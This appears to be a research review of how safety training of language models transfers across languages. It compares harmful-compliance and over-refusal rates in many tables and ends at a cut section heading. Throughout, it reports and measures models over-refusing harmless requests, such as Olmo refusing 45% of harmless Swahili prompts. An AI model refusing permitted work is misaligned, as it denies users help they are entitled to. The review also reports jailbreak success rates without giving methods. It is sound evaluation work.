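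But the choice of source language mattered more than how closely it was related to the target language. Training on French left harmful compliance in Slovak at 1.9%, while training on Czech, which is very close to Slovak, left it at 6.1%. Latvian was one of the worst sources for Lithuanian, its nearest living relative. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

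After training on English pairs only, the larger, 70-billion-parameter model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests in Polish and 3.2% in Czech, but 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Its average across the six languages that the study classes as low-resource was 9.1%, compared with 3.3% for the smaller model.

Transfer was surprisingly worse in the more capable model, and the language of the replies may explain why. The 70-billion-parameter model nearly always replied in the language of the prompt. After English-only training, the smaller one answered only 23% of Slovak prompts in Slovak and 41% of Czech prompts in Czech. It probably switched to English for the others, and may have refused because it was writing in the language of its safety training. If so, a Slovak speaker would get a safe reply in the wrong language, and the weight from English to Slovak would partly measure this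 switching.

Transfer can also fail entirely. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested it on MultiJail in six other languages. Harmful compliance fell from 14.0% to 6.0% in Italian, from 13.3% to 5.7% in Korean and from 9.5% to 2.5% in Thai. In Javanese it rose from 19.7% to 35.9%, which would imply a negative weight, but on a second test set it fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%. Harmful compliance in Swahili stayed at about 95% under SFT and seven other methods. Because the failure was so uniform, the cause may lie more in the model's Swahili or in the scoring than in any of the methods.

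### MSafeTemp: refusals in 44 languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested transfer on a much larger scale. They built MSafeTemp, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with training data in 44 languages and test data in 60. Sixteen of the test languages are absent from the training data, so the models' refusals in those languages come only from transfer and any earlier safety training.

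Because language models can refuse to translate harmful requests, the researchers used templates. Google's Gemma 4 31B found the few words that made an English request harmful and replaced them with labelled slots, such as "illicit substance" or "protected group". The model could then translate the harmless template and fill the slots in the new language. Filling them with harmful words produced a new harmful request, while using innocent words produced a harmless request with almost the same wording. For some requests, the model filled the slots with local groups, institutions or events. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B checked the results.

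Each template had three phrasings, and each phrasing was filled with up to five sets of harmful words, so one English request could yield up to 15 requests in every language. The training data and the main test were built from different English requests. The training data used 2,000 from WildGuardMix, most of them written as jailbreaks, and the main test used 200 plainer ones from HarmBench.

The full training mix, used for the open Swiss model Apertus, contained 207,792 refusals, or about 4,700 per language if they were evenly spread. It also had about 201,000 harmless requests with helpful answers and 1.85 million general instructions. Llama and Olmo, an open American model, received a sample of 400,000 of its 2.26 million rows, which works out to about 840 refusals per language. The refusal counts overstate the variety of the data, because every refusal in a language derives from one of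 the same 2,000 requests.

The researchers first ran one pass of SFT over the mix, then applied DPO to pairs of replies generated largely by the fine-tuned model. Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, only 5,088 concerned harmful requests, because after SFT the model seldom produced a harmful answer to use as the rejected reply. The other 91% trained it to answer helpfully instead of refusing unnecessarily.

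### Trained and held-out languages

The table shows results after both stages for models that had already received some safety training. The harmful-compliance rates are for translated HarmBench requests. The over-refusal rates are averages of Neuwinger and colleagues' figures for each language.

| Model | Languages | Harmful compliance, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
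| Apertus 8B | 43 trained | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.4% → 6.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 16 held out | 11.0% → 2.3% | 6.9% → 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 trained | 16.0% → 2.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 held out | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.0% → 6.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 43 trained | 24.3% → 2.8% | 2.6% → 22.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 16 held out | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.3% → 14.1% |

In Llama, non-English languages with about 840 refusals of their own ended only 0.1 percentage points safer than languages with none. In Apertus, non-English languages with about 4,700 ended 1.2 points safer. At these totals, a language's own examples added very little safety on average.

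Icelandic and Welsh may still need safety examples of their own. Apertus had 207,792 refusals in other languages, so even an average transfer weight of 0.02 would give a held-out language an effective dose of about 4,200 examples. The same weight would give about 740 in Llama. Most English curves are flat by 4,200 examples and nearly flat by 740. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a weight of 0.02 from a weight of 1, though the difference would matter greatly to a developer with only a few hundred examples in total. It also doesn't show what the first hundred Icelandic examples would do for a model with safety training only in English.

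After safety training, Apertus complied with 0.1% of requests with local content in held-out languages, down from 13.7%, and the final rate was the same in trained languages. Such requests might have been harder to cover through transfer, since a model may not recognise a local slur or extremist group as harmful. They did expose different weaknesses before training. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared local and generic versions of the same requests, fewer than half of those that succeeded in either version succeeded in both.

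Two African languages account for most of the remaining gap in Apertus. Without Hausa and Zulu, the held-out average after training would be 1.4%.

| Language | In the training data | Harmful compliance in Apertus, before and after | Over-refusal in Apertus, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 0.0% → 4.3% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 27.3% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 7.1% → 10.5% |
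| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 3.8% → 0.0% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 3.3% → 0.0% |

Here the languages with their own examples improved far more, even though two of them started much worse. Zulu gained little, although the training data included Swahili, another Bantu language. Transfer weights into Hausa and Zulu may be very low, as we would expect if Apertus represents harm in these languages poorly. Part of Yoruba's improvement, however, probably came from the model's refusing indiscriminately. Compliance with localized requests in Hausa fell from 17.0% to zero, which does not fit the overall pattern.

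The pattern is weaker in Llama. Its highest rate after training was 6.4%, in Zulu, down from 26.9%. Estonian and Finnish, both in the training data, had the highest rates among the European languages, at just over 4%.

The models' earlier safety training also contributed to these results, but perhaps not much. When the researchers put the base version of Apertus through the same two stages, it ended at 1.5% harmful compliance across all 60 languages, compared with 1.4% for the version that had already learned to refuse.

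### Amharic in Olmo

Harmful compliance on translated requests rose in only one of 177 combinations of language and model. Olmo's rate in Amharic went from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. The Amharic data probably didn't cause the increase, because the rate in Amharic fell in both other models.

A likely explanation is that Olmo was never safe in Amharic. Before training it refused only 0.6% of harmless Amharic requests, and its low compliance with harmful ones may have come from replies too poor to be useful. Its compliance was similarly low in Georgian and Armenian, where it also refused almost nothing. The training mix included Amharic answers to harmless requests, which could have improved Olmo's Amharic enough for it to give usable answers to harmful ones. In that case its ability to answer would have grown faster than its tendency to refuse. After training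 it refused none of the harmless Amharic requests.

Amharic's 23.1% harmful rate may also be based on very few replies. Olmo's final multilingual average includes at least one group with fewer than 30 scored replies. If that group is Amharic, the rate could come from as few as 3 harmful replies out of 13. Without Amharic, Olmo's average for trained languages would be 2.3% instead of 2.8%, and its gap between trained and held-out languages would double to one percentage point.

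### The cost in over-refusal

SFT made three of the four models much safer across the 60 languages, but also made them refuse more harmless requests. DPO then undid this to very different degrees.

| Model | Harmful compliance: original, after SFT, after DPO | Over-refusal: original, after SFT, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3%, 3.0%, 1.4% | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3%, 3.0%, 1.3% | 23.2%, 13.5%, 6.0% |
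| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9%, 1.7%, 2.0% | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5%, 4.3%, 2.9% | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% |

DPO removed about nine-tenths of the increase in over-refusal in Llama but only a third of it in Olmo. Both Apertus models ended with less over-refusal than they had at the start. The newer one rarely complied with harmful requests to begin with but often refused harmless ones, so the main benefit of the whole procedure was to make it more helpful.

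After both stages, Olmo refused 45% of harmless requests in Swahili and 44% in Estonian. In Belarusian, a held-out language, the rate rose from 9% to 36%. The English rate stayed at about 10% throughout, so an English test would have missed the problem. Safety examples in other languages can therefore increase over-refusal in a language, just as they can increase refusal of harmful requests.

These rates probably overstate the problem. Native and fluent speakers of 11 languages reviewed a sample of the prompts and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. They often disagreed because a softened request still sounded harmful. Many of the refusals after SFT were also partial or hedged. The loss of general ability is harder to dismiss, particularly in mathematics. Llama's accuracy on a set of school problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5% over the two stages.

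### RefusEU's near-zero result on MultiJail

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public Llama 3.1 8B model trained on RefusEU on MultiJail. It gave harmful replies to 0.1% of the prompts in Arabic, Korean and Thai and to none in the other six non-English languages. Of those nine languages, only Italian is in RefusEU. The average rate was 3.3% for the original Llama and 0.9% for the version trained on MSafeTemp. Taken at face value, pairs in 12 European languages transferred almost perfectly to Swahili, Bengali and Javanese.

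The model would get the same score if it refused every request, harmful or not, and RefusEU's training pairs include no harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and Neuwinger and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for this model.

The closest evidence comes from a test of 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. Training the smaller abliterated Llama on all 12 languages lowered its average score from 3.76 to 3.64 in the six high-resource languages and from 2.05 to 1.71 in the six low-resource ones. In Latvian, its score fell from 1.69 to 1.00, the lowest possible. The larger model's average in the low-resource languages also fell, from 4.15 to 3.31.

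Unnecessary refusals could produce such scores, but so could garbled text or replies in the wrong language, which were common in the smaller model. After training on all 12 languages, that model answered only 22% of the French safety prompts in French. The public model may also differ from the ones in this test, and the test covered none of the Asian or African languages in MultiJail. The public model's near-zero rate is weak evidence of transfer until someone tests it with harmless requests in those languages. The MSafeTemp results are more informative because they include over-refusal for every language.

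### The unknown dose in current models

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested eight open models on HarmBench, with no training beyond what their developers had done. The figures below for translated requests are averages across languages, and the jailbreak figures are for localized requests placed inside standard jailbreak texts.

| Model | Harmful compliance, English originals | Harmful compliance, translated | Harmful compliance, with a jailbreak | Over-refusal, without a jailbreak |
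|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 31.8% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 30.9% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 4.6% |

Olmo's English safety training seems to have transferred badly to other languages. It complied with none of the 200 English requests but with 13.7% of the translations. Llama, by contrast, was least safe in English. Gemma complied less often with translated HarmBench requests than with the English originals, but on the held-out WildGuardMix requests its compliance rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation.

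Qwen3.5 27B has almost no room to improve on these requests, even with a jailbreak, so adding 100 Zulu safety examples wouldn't show how many Zulu needs. Olmo has more room to improve, but we still wouldn't know how many Zulu examples its safety training was already worth before the experiment.

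## Whether low-resource languages level off at a worse rate

Transfer can reduce the number of safety examples a language needs, but the language may still end up less safe than English. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for a worse plateau. The researchers trained one model on the same data in ten languages and found much smaller gains in the five low-resource ones. They traced the problem to pre-training, which would mean that more safety examples could do little to fix it. Later experiments suggest that much of the gap depends on the training method and data.

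### The same data in ten languages

Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4's harmful rate was 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones. To test whether safety training could close such a gap, they used the base version of Llama 2 7B and HH-RLHF, a collection of paired replies in which people had marked the better one. They translated the English data with NLLB-1.3B into Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and into Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

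They first applied SFT to all the languages together, then added reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model learns from the pairs to score replies and the main model learns to write replies that score well. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 for comparison. GPT-4 sorted the replies into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and the harmful rates below leave out the irrelevant ones.

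| Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant replies, high-resource | Relevant replies, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| After SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the others. The difference was larger when training used one language at a time. Training only on English examples cut the English rate from 86% to 43%, while the Kamba rate went from 74% to 75% after training only on Kamba examples.

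The base model had complied about equally in low- and high-resource languages, and the training data was balanced between languages. Shen and colleagues therefore argued that the gap came from pre-training, which had given the model too little low-resource text for safety training to build on. They tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. After the same SFT, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama's in both low- and high-resource languages, so the extra pre-training helped a little but did not narrow the gap.

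The results for individual languages in the two groups also overlap. SFT lowered the rate by 20 points in Hausa and by only 8 in French. More than half of the replies in both groups were irrelevant. When these are included in the total, the share of harmful replies stayed at about 20% in the low-resource languages and fell only from 25% to 22% in the high-resource ones. Even Meta's chat model had a harmful rate of 30% in English, although Deng and colleagues measured 0.6% for Llama2-chat on MultiJail. The prompts differed, but a gap this large is a reason not to read these rates as plateaus.

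In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) review 207 studies and call safety training after pre-training "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages. They acknowledge that their main figures come largely from Shen and colleagues and need replication.

Their own experiment points to a milder problem. They tested classifiers that detect harmful content in standard American English and 50 other English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% in the other dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect data reduced the gap in accuracy to at most 0.2 percentage points, but in six dialects the classifiers still missed harmful content about 6 percentage points more often. By that measure, those dialects would level off at a slightly worse rate after a very large improvement, though classifiers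 of English text may behave differently from assistants answering in Kamba.

### Weak understanding of the request

A model that barely understands a language may be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as the tests of harmfulness directions in Amharic suggested. More safety examples could still reduce how often it complies with harmful requests by teaching it to refuse nearly everything in that language. A fair comparison of where languages level off therefore has to hold the rate of over-refusal equal across them.

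The bell-shaped scores used earlier show how much this matters. Let d be the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, measured in standard deviations. If developers accept over-refusal of 5%, the lowest harmful-compliance rate the model can reach is

p = Φ(1.645 − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Separation d | Lowest harmful compliance at 5% over-refusal |
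|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 74% |

Under these assumptions, safety examples lower the plateau only if they increase d. If they just make the model more cautious, developers need something else, such as more ordinary text in the language.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may level off at a worse failure rate in Swahili than in higher-resource languages. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained it on 100 safety examples in each of seven languages and tested it on AdvBench-X, a translated set of about 500 harmful instructions. Its failure rate in Swahili was 99.0% before SFT and 98.5% after. Eight preference-training methods, including DPO, left the rate between 96.9% and 99.0%, and their own method lowered it to 85.0%. The model scored 2.4 out of 10 in a Swahili conversation test, compared with 7.8 in English. Zhao and colleagues counted off-topic replies as failures,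 so many of the Swahili failures may have been useless replies rather than harmful ones.

Gemma 2 9B scored 6.2 on the same conversation test, and its Swahili failure rate was only 5.2% before any of this training. A high plateau in Swahili would therefore come from a particular model's weak Swahili, and a later model with better Swahili might not have it.

### Faulty translations

Translation errors can slow the fall or raise the plateau, depending on whether they are random or consistent. Suppose that a random share of the translated examples teaches the model nothing, and that a share f remains useful. The simple curve becomes

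r(n) = p + (s − p) · exp(−fn/k)

If half the examples are useful, the language needs twice as many to reach the same point, but the plateau stays where it was.

Consistent translation errors are worse than inconsistent ones. If a translator always replaces the slang name of a drug with a harmless word, the training data never pairs that name with a refusal. Another thousand examples from the same translator would repeat the mistake, while a few from a native speaker might correct it. The rate of unsafe responses would level off early, then fall again when the source of the data changed.

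Shen and colleagues balanced the number of examples across languages, but they could not balance translation quality, and NLLB was probably less accurate in Kamba than in French. They also used NLLB to translate the test requests and the replies. Poor results in Kamba could therefore come from the model, the translator, or both.

Zhao and colleagues compared data translated by three versions of NLLB, with 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. The results of standard training methods varied considerably with the translator. When they increased the number of examples per language, every method showed diminishing returns, and some standard methods eventually got worse. Consistent errors in the added examples would produce this pattern, but overfitting could too. Both comparisons use averages across languages, so they don't show whether Swahili suffered more than Chinese.

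### Reward models near chance

Reinforcement learning has a weakness of its own. Shen and colleagues found that their reward model preferred the better reply 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. As a rough approximation, suppose that every judgement pushes the main model equally hard, towards safety if correct and away from it if wrong. With accuracy a, the average push is proportional to

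2a − 1

The share of correct judgements minus the share of incorrect ones is about 0.27 in the high-resource languages and −0.01 in the low-resource ones. Because correct and incorrect judgements cancel out in the low-resource languages, more reinforcement learning prompts would add no safety there.

SFT and DPO don't use a separate reward model, so this problem cannot explain a plateau under either method. It doesn't fully explain the reinforcement-learning results either, because that stage left the model less safe than SFT alone did in both groups, even though the reward model did better than chance in the high-resource languages.

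The weakness may not be permanent. Lucas and colleagues write that a reward model trained only on high-resource languages would refute their argument if it were equally accurate in low-resource ones. A good start would be to replicate the 49.4% result with a current base model, since the original reward model was built on an early LLaMA model.

### The same examples with another method

If training adjusts the wrong parameters, adding examples may achieve little, while a different method could make the model safer with the same examples. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present results that seem to show this. They looked for "safety pathways", chains of neurons in successive layers that contribute to refusals. They kept neurons that ranked in the top 3% of their layer for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they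 tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if altering one changed the other.

Disabling these pathways in Llama 3.1 8B raised harmful compliance on AdvBench-x from 31% to 60%, while disabling random pathways of the same size raised it to only 34%. The researchers then fine-tuned only the parameters in the English pathways, less than 1% of the total, on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. The update rule is

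θ_new = θ − η · (m ⊙ ∇L)

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The mask m is 1 for parameters in the pathways and 0 for all others, which therefore stay fixed.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with those of Zhao and colleagues' method, called MPO.

| Test and language | Before | SFT | MPO | Pathway training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
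| AdvBench-x, Chinese | 12.50% | 1.73% | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| AdvBench-x, Bengali | 40.12% | 18.23% | 7.10% | 2.12% |
| AdvBench-x, Swahili | 48.56% | 17.27% | 5.37% | 1.35% |
| MultiJail, Chinese | 20.32% | 9.84% | 0.95% | 3.17% |
| MultiJail, Bengali | 49.52% | 31.75% | 12.38% | 10.79% |
| MultiJail, Swahili | 37.78% | 39.37% | 10.79% | 5.71% |

The comparison between SFT and pathway training is not fair. Miao and colleagues' SFT figures exactly match Zhao and colleagues', so they evidently come from the earlier experiment with 100 examples per language. Miao and colleagues used different data for their own training and don't state how much. They used 802 harmful requests to find the pathways and may have trained on the same ones. The scoring may differ too. For Gemma 2 in Bengali, the rate on MultiJail before training is 20.3% in their main comparison and 13.0% in another test.

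The SFT and MPO columns do allow a fair comparison, because both methods used the same 100 requests per language. MPO starts from the observation that Llama strongly prefers a refusal to a harmful answer in English but barely does so in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues measure this preference with a reward gap,

RG = log π(y_safe | x)/|y_safe| − log π(y_harm | x)/|y_harm|

where π(y | x) is the probability of reply y to request x and |y| is its length. On a sample of 100 requests, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. MPO trains the model until the gap for each translated request approaches the English gap for the same request, and it penalises changes to the model's internal representation of the English version.

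With the same 100 requests, Llama's Swahili rate on AdvBench-x was 5.37% after MPO, compared with 17.27% after SFT. Llama could therefore reach a lower rate in Swahili without more requests, though MPO, like DPO, also learned from harmful replies. MPO did not close the gap between languages, and on MultiJail the Bengali and Swahili rates were still more than ten times the Chinese one.

Zhao and colleagues lowered the rates further, but usefulness also fell. When they replaced the English gap with a fixed target of 2.0, the average rate on MultiJail fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, and the Swahili rate fell from 10.8% to 6.0%. The average conversation score dropped from 5.25 to 4.47, and the Arabic score from 5.38 to 3.43. The rate at which a language levels off therefore depends partly on how much usefulness developers will give up.

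### Ordinary fine-tuning with stronger settings

Miao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models in more ordinary ways, updating either all the parameters or, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), only a small set of added ones. The table gives the average rates across languages.

| Model and test | All parameters | LoRA | Pathway training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 0.74% | 0.69% | 0.88% |
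| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 8.89% | 5.94% | 4.97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 0.46% | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 8.70% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 6.20% | 5.24% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 24.48% | 24.90% | 8.29% |

For Llama on AdvBench-x, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than pathway training, with an average rate of 0.74% across 12 languages, including Swahili. If each language counts equally, the Swahili rate was at most 8.9%, about half the 17% that Zhao and colleagues measured after SFT. Llama could therefore get well below 17% in Swahili without any special choice of parameters. The larger improvement may have come from more examples or from stronger training, since Miao and colleagues used a learning rate at least 50 times as high.

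The Qwen3-8B results best support the idea that ordinary fine-tuning changes the wrong parameters, but they are odd. Training 4,773 units chosen by joint activity alone gave a rate of 23.5% on MultiJail. Adding 265 more units reduced it to 8.3%, but training all 7,050 safety neurons gave 23.7%. A change this large from so few units may be due to some other difference between the runs.

In an earlier study, *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found much less difference between the methods. They trained the same model on translations of 802 requests and refusals. Updating all the parameters left an average rate of 9.25% on MultiJail, and updating only selected safety neurons left 8.75%. Their average did not include Swahili, which may explain part of the disagreement with Miao and colleagues. For Llama, the rates were 3.76% and 2.22%, respectively.

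However, updating all of a model's parameters can badly damage it. In the same study, doing so cut Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 79% to 13%, while training only selected neurons left accuracy unchanged. The choice of which parameters to train may matter more for preserving a model's abilities than for its final level of safety.

The very low rates in Swahili also call for some caution. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge, and its verdicts matched those of a second automatic judge on 97% of English replies but only 65% of Swahili ones. Over-refusal stayed at or below 5.6% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but XSTest was originally in English, and the researchers report no separate Swahili result.

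Results with much more data suggest the same. After the MSafeTemp training, Apertus was nearly as safe in Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili as in its other trained languages, though high over-refusal in Yoruba may be masking a worse plateau there.

### What a language's own examples add

Miao and colleagues also tested whether a language stays less safe without examples of its own, by leaving one language at a time out of Gemma's pathway training data. Harmful compliance on MultiJail still fell in the omitted language, from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean, from 13.7% to 2.9% for Nepali and from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. Training on every language lowered the rate by a further 0.3 points in Korean, to 1.6%, and by a further 3.2 points in Bengali, to 4.1%.

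Bengali examples mattered more for Llama. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that training without them lowered its Bengali rates on the two tests from 66% and 73% to between 12% and 16%. Training with them lowered the rates to 0.6% on AdvBench-x and 6.0% on MultiJail. A researcher who relied only on transfer from other languages might have mistaken the 12% to 16% rates for a Bengali plateau.

Miao and colleagues offer an approximate account of how the two sources of improvement combine. A small update changes the safety loss in language N by about

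ΔL_N ≈ −η · (g_E · g_N + α‖g_N‖²)

where g_E and g_N are the gradients for English and for language N, taken over the pathway parameters that the two languages share, and α is the weight of the examples in N. The first term is the help from English, which is large if the two gradients point the same way and negative if they conflict. The second is the help from the language's own examples, and it is never negative.

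This explains why a language can improve with no examples of its own, and why examples in that language still help when transfer is weak. It doesn't explain why training fewer parameters should work better, because the second term would be at least as large if the sum ran over all the parameters.

English examples alone gave inconsistent results. In Miao and colleagues' study, English examples reduced Gemma's average rate on AdvBench-x from 3.8% to 1.2%, and adding translations brought it to 0.2%. In the study by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, English examples alone raised Gemma's rate from 7.8% to 42.9%. Qwen3-8B's rate on MultiJail was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% when the data included translations. It is unclear whether the English examples helped Qwen3-8B at all, because Miao and colleagues give its untrained rate as 15.2% in one comparison and 28.1% in another. In both studies,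 translated examples made the rates lower and more consistent.

### When 28,000 examples made models less safe

Training on more examples can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach three smaller chat models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse harmful requests as OpenAI's stronger o1-mini does. They used LoRA to fine-tune the models on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 multilingual prompts from XSafety. Harmful compliance on MultiJail rose in all three models, by as much as 16.6 percentage points. In languages absent from the training data, the effect varied from model to model.

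The researchers suggest three causes. Some of the teacher's replies were nuanced "boundary" refusals, which may have made refusing and helping harder to tell apart. The smaller models may have copied and amplified the teacher's weaknesses. They may also have lost some of their original safety training (catastrophic forgetting).

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the first explanation by removing the boundary replies. This reduced or reversed the damage, and harmful compliance fell in two of the models, although all the training still weakened mathematical reasoning. The simple curve r(n) never rises, so it cannot describe the original result. Researchers who tested only the full data set might have wrongly concluded that none of these models could become safer in other languages.

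### One dose fits two curves

Even when examples help, testing only one number of examples can't show whether a language's rate levels off higher or falls more slowly. In Zhao and colleagues' SFT results on AdvBench-x, for example, 100 examples per language reduced Llama's rate from 12.50% to 1.73% in Chinese and from 48.56% to 17.27% in Swahili. Under the simplifying assumptions that refusals follow the simple curve, Chinese has a plateau of zero, and transfer between languages is negligible, the constant k for Chinese is about 51 examples.

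Swahili could have the same plateau as Chinese, zero, and a k of about 97, in which case it would need nearly twice as many examples. Or it could have the same k as Chinese and a plateau of about 12%.

| Swahili examples | Slower fall, same plateau | Same speed, worse plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 200 | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 12.3% |

Both curves fit the two measured points exactly, as would many others between them. At 200 examples they differ by almost seven percentage points, which is enough to detect with a test of 500 requests. Zhao and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data but reported only averages across languages. Swahili results from similar runs, reported separately, would show which curve is more accurate.

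## How measurement can hide or imitate a plateau

Separate results for each language can still mislead if researchers report only the harmful-compliance rate. If they sort every reply to a harmful request into one of three classes, the shares add up to one:

c + f + i = 1

A model can comply with a harmful request, refuse it or give an invalid response, so the harmful-compliance rate can fall without any rise in the refusal rate. Suppose that a model complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests, refuses 40 and answers 20 with nonsense. If poor fine-tuning damages its ability to use the language, it might comply with 20, refuse 40 and answer 40 with nonsense. Its harmful-compliance rate would halve while its refusal rate stayed at 40%.

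The rate can also stay level, or even rise, while the model is learning to refuse. Let a be the share of valid replies that comply. Then

c = (1 − i) · a

Safety examples in a language the model handles poorly may lower a by teaching the model to refuse and lower i by improving its command of the language. These effects change c in opposite directions, and in this invented case they cancel out.

| Safety examples (invented data) | Invalid | Refused | Harmful compliance | Harmful share of valid replies |
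|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 30% |
| 300 | 30% | 58% | 12% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 78% | 12% | 13% |

Anyone who recorded only harmful compliance would see a plateau at 12% and conclude that the examples did nothing.

Something similar may have happened to the base version of Olmo 3. Neuwinger and colleagues found that it gave harmful replies to 2.1% of MultiJail's prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, but more than half of its replies ran to the length limit. After fine-tuning on the MSafeTemp safety data, the rate of harmful replies in these languages was 4.4%. In English, the rate fell from 7.0% to 0.6%.

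### Off-target replies in African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured all three shares in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, some adapted to African settings or written for the purpose. A judge model, GPT-4.1, labelled each reply as harmful, a refusal or off-target.

GPT-3.5 complied with nearly the same share of prompts in English (39.9%) and the African languages (38.1%). But it refused only 17.8% of prompts in the African languages, compared with 56.3% in English, and gave off-target replies to 44.1%, compared with 3.8%. Of the replies that addressed the request, 41% were harmful in English and 68% in the African languages. Across 16 models, average compliance was about 16% in English and 17% in the African languages, while refusals were 78% in English and 63%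 in the African languages.

For each of six languages, three native speakers also labelled five models' replies to the same 50 prompts. The last column is calculated from their majority labels.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Off-target | Harmful share of on-target replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% | 45% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 53% |
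| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 53% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% | 56% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% | 59% |

Amharic has the lowest harmful-compliance rate of the six and the highest harmful share among on-target replies. The last column is also an imperfect measure, because the requests a model understands may differ from the ones it doesn't understand. Researchers should report it alongside the three shares.

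Harmless prompts help to show whether off-target replies come from poor comprehension, because the model has no harm to avoid. GPT-4o went off-target on 13% of the harmless prompts in English, 39% in Amharic and 40% in Yoruba.

A newer model can lose this accidental protection. On the prompts written for African settings, Grok-3 complied with 13.1% in Amharic and went off-target on 50.2%, while Grok-4.3 complied with 18.4% and went off-target on 27.4%. About a quarter of each model's on-target replies were harmful, so compliance rose because Grok-4.3 went off-target less often. The same thing may have happened to Olmo in Amharic after the MSafeTemp training.

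Small models may be getting the same accidental protection in Swahili. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated 70 harmful questions into six languages and tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. Models that officially support only English generally complied less often in Bengali and Swahili than in Chinese and Italian. The researchers suspect a "capability deficit", in which the models could not write coherent Swahili. They did not test this explanation directly, and their classifier had only two labels, safe and unsafe.

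### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

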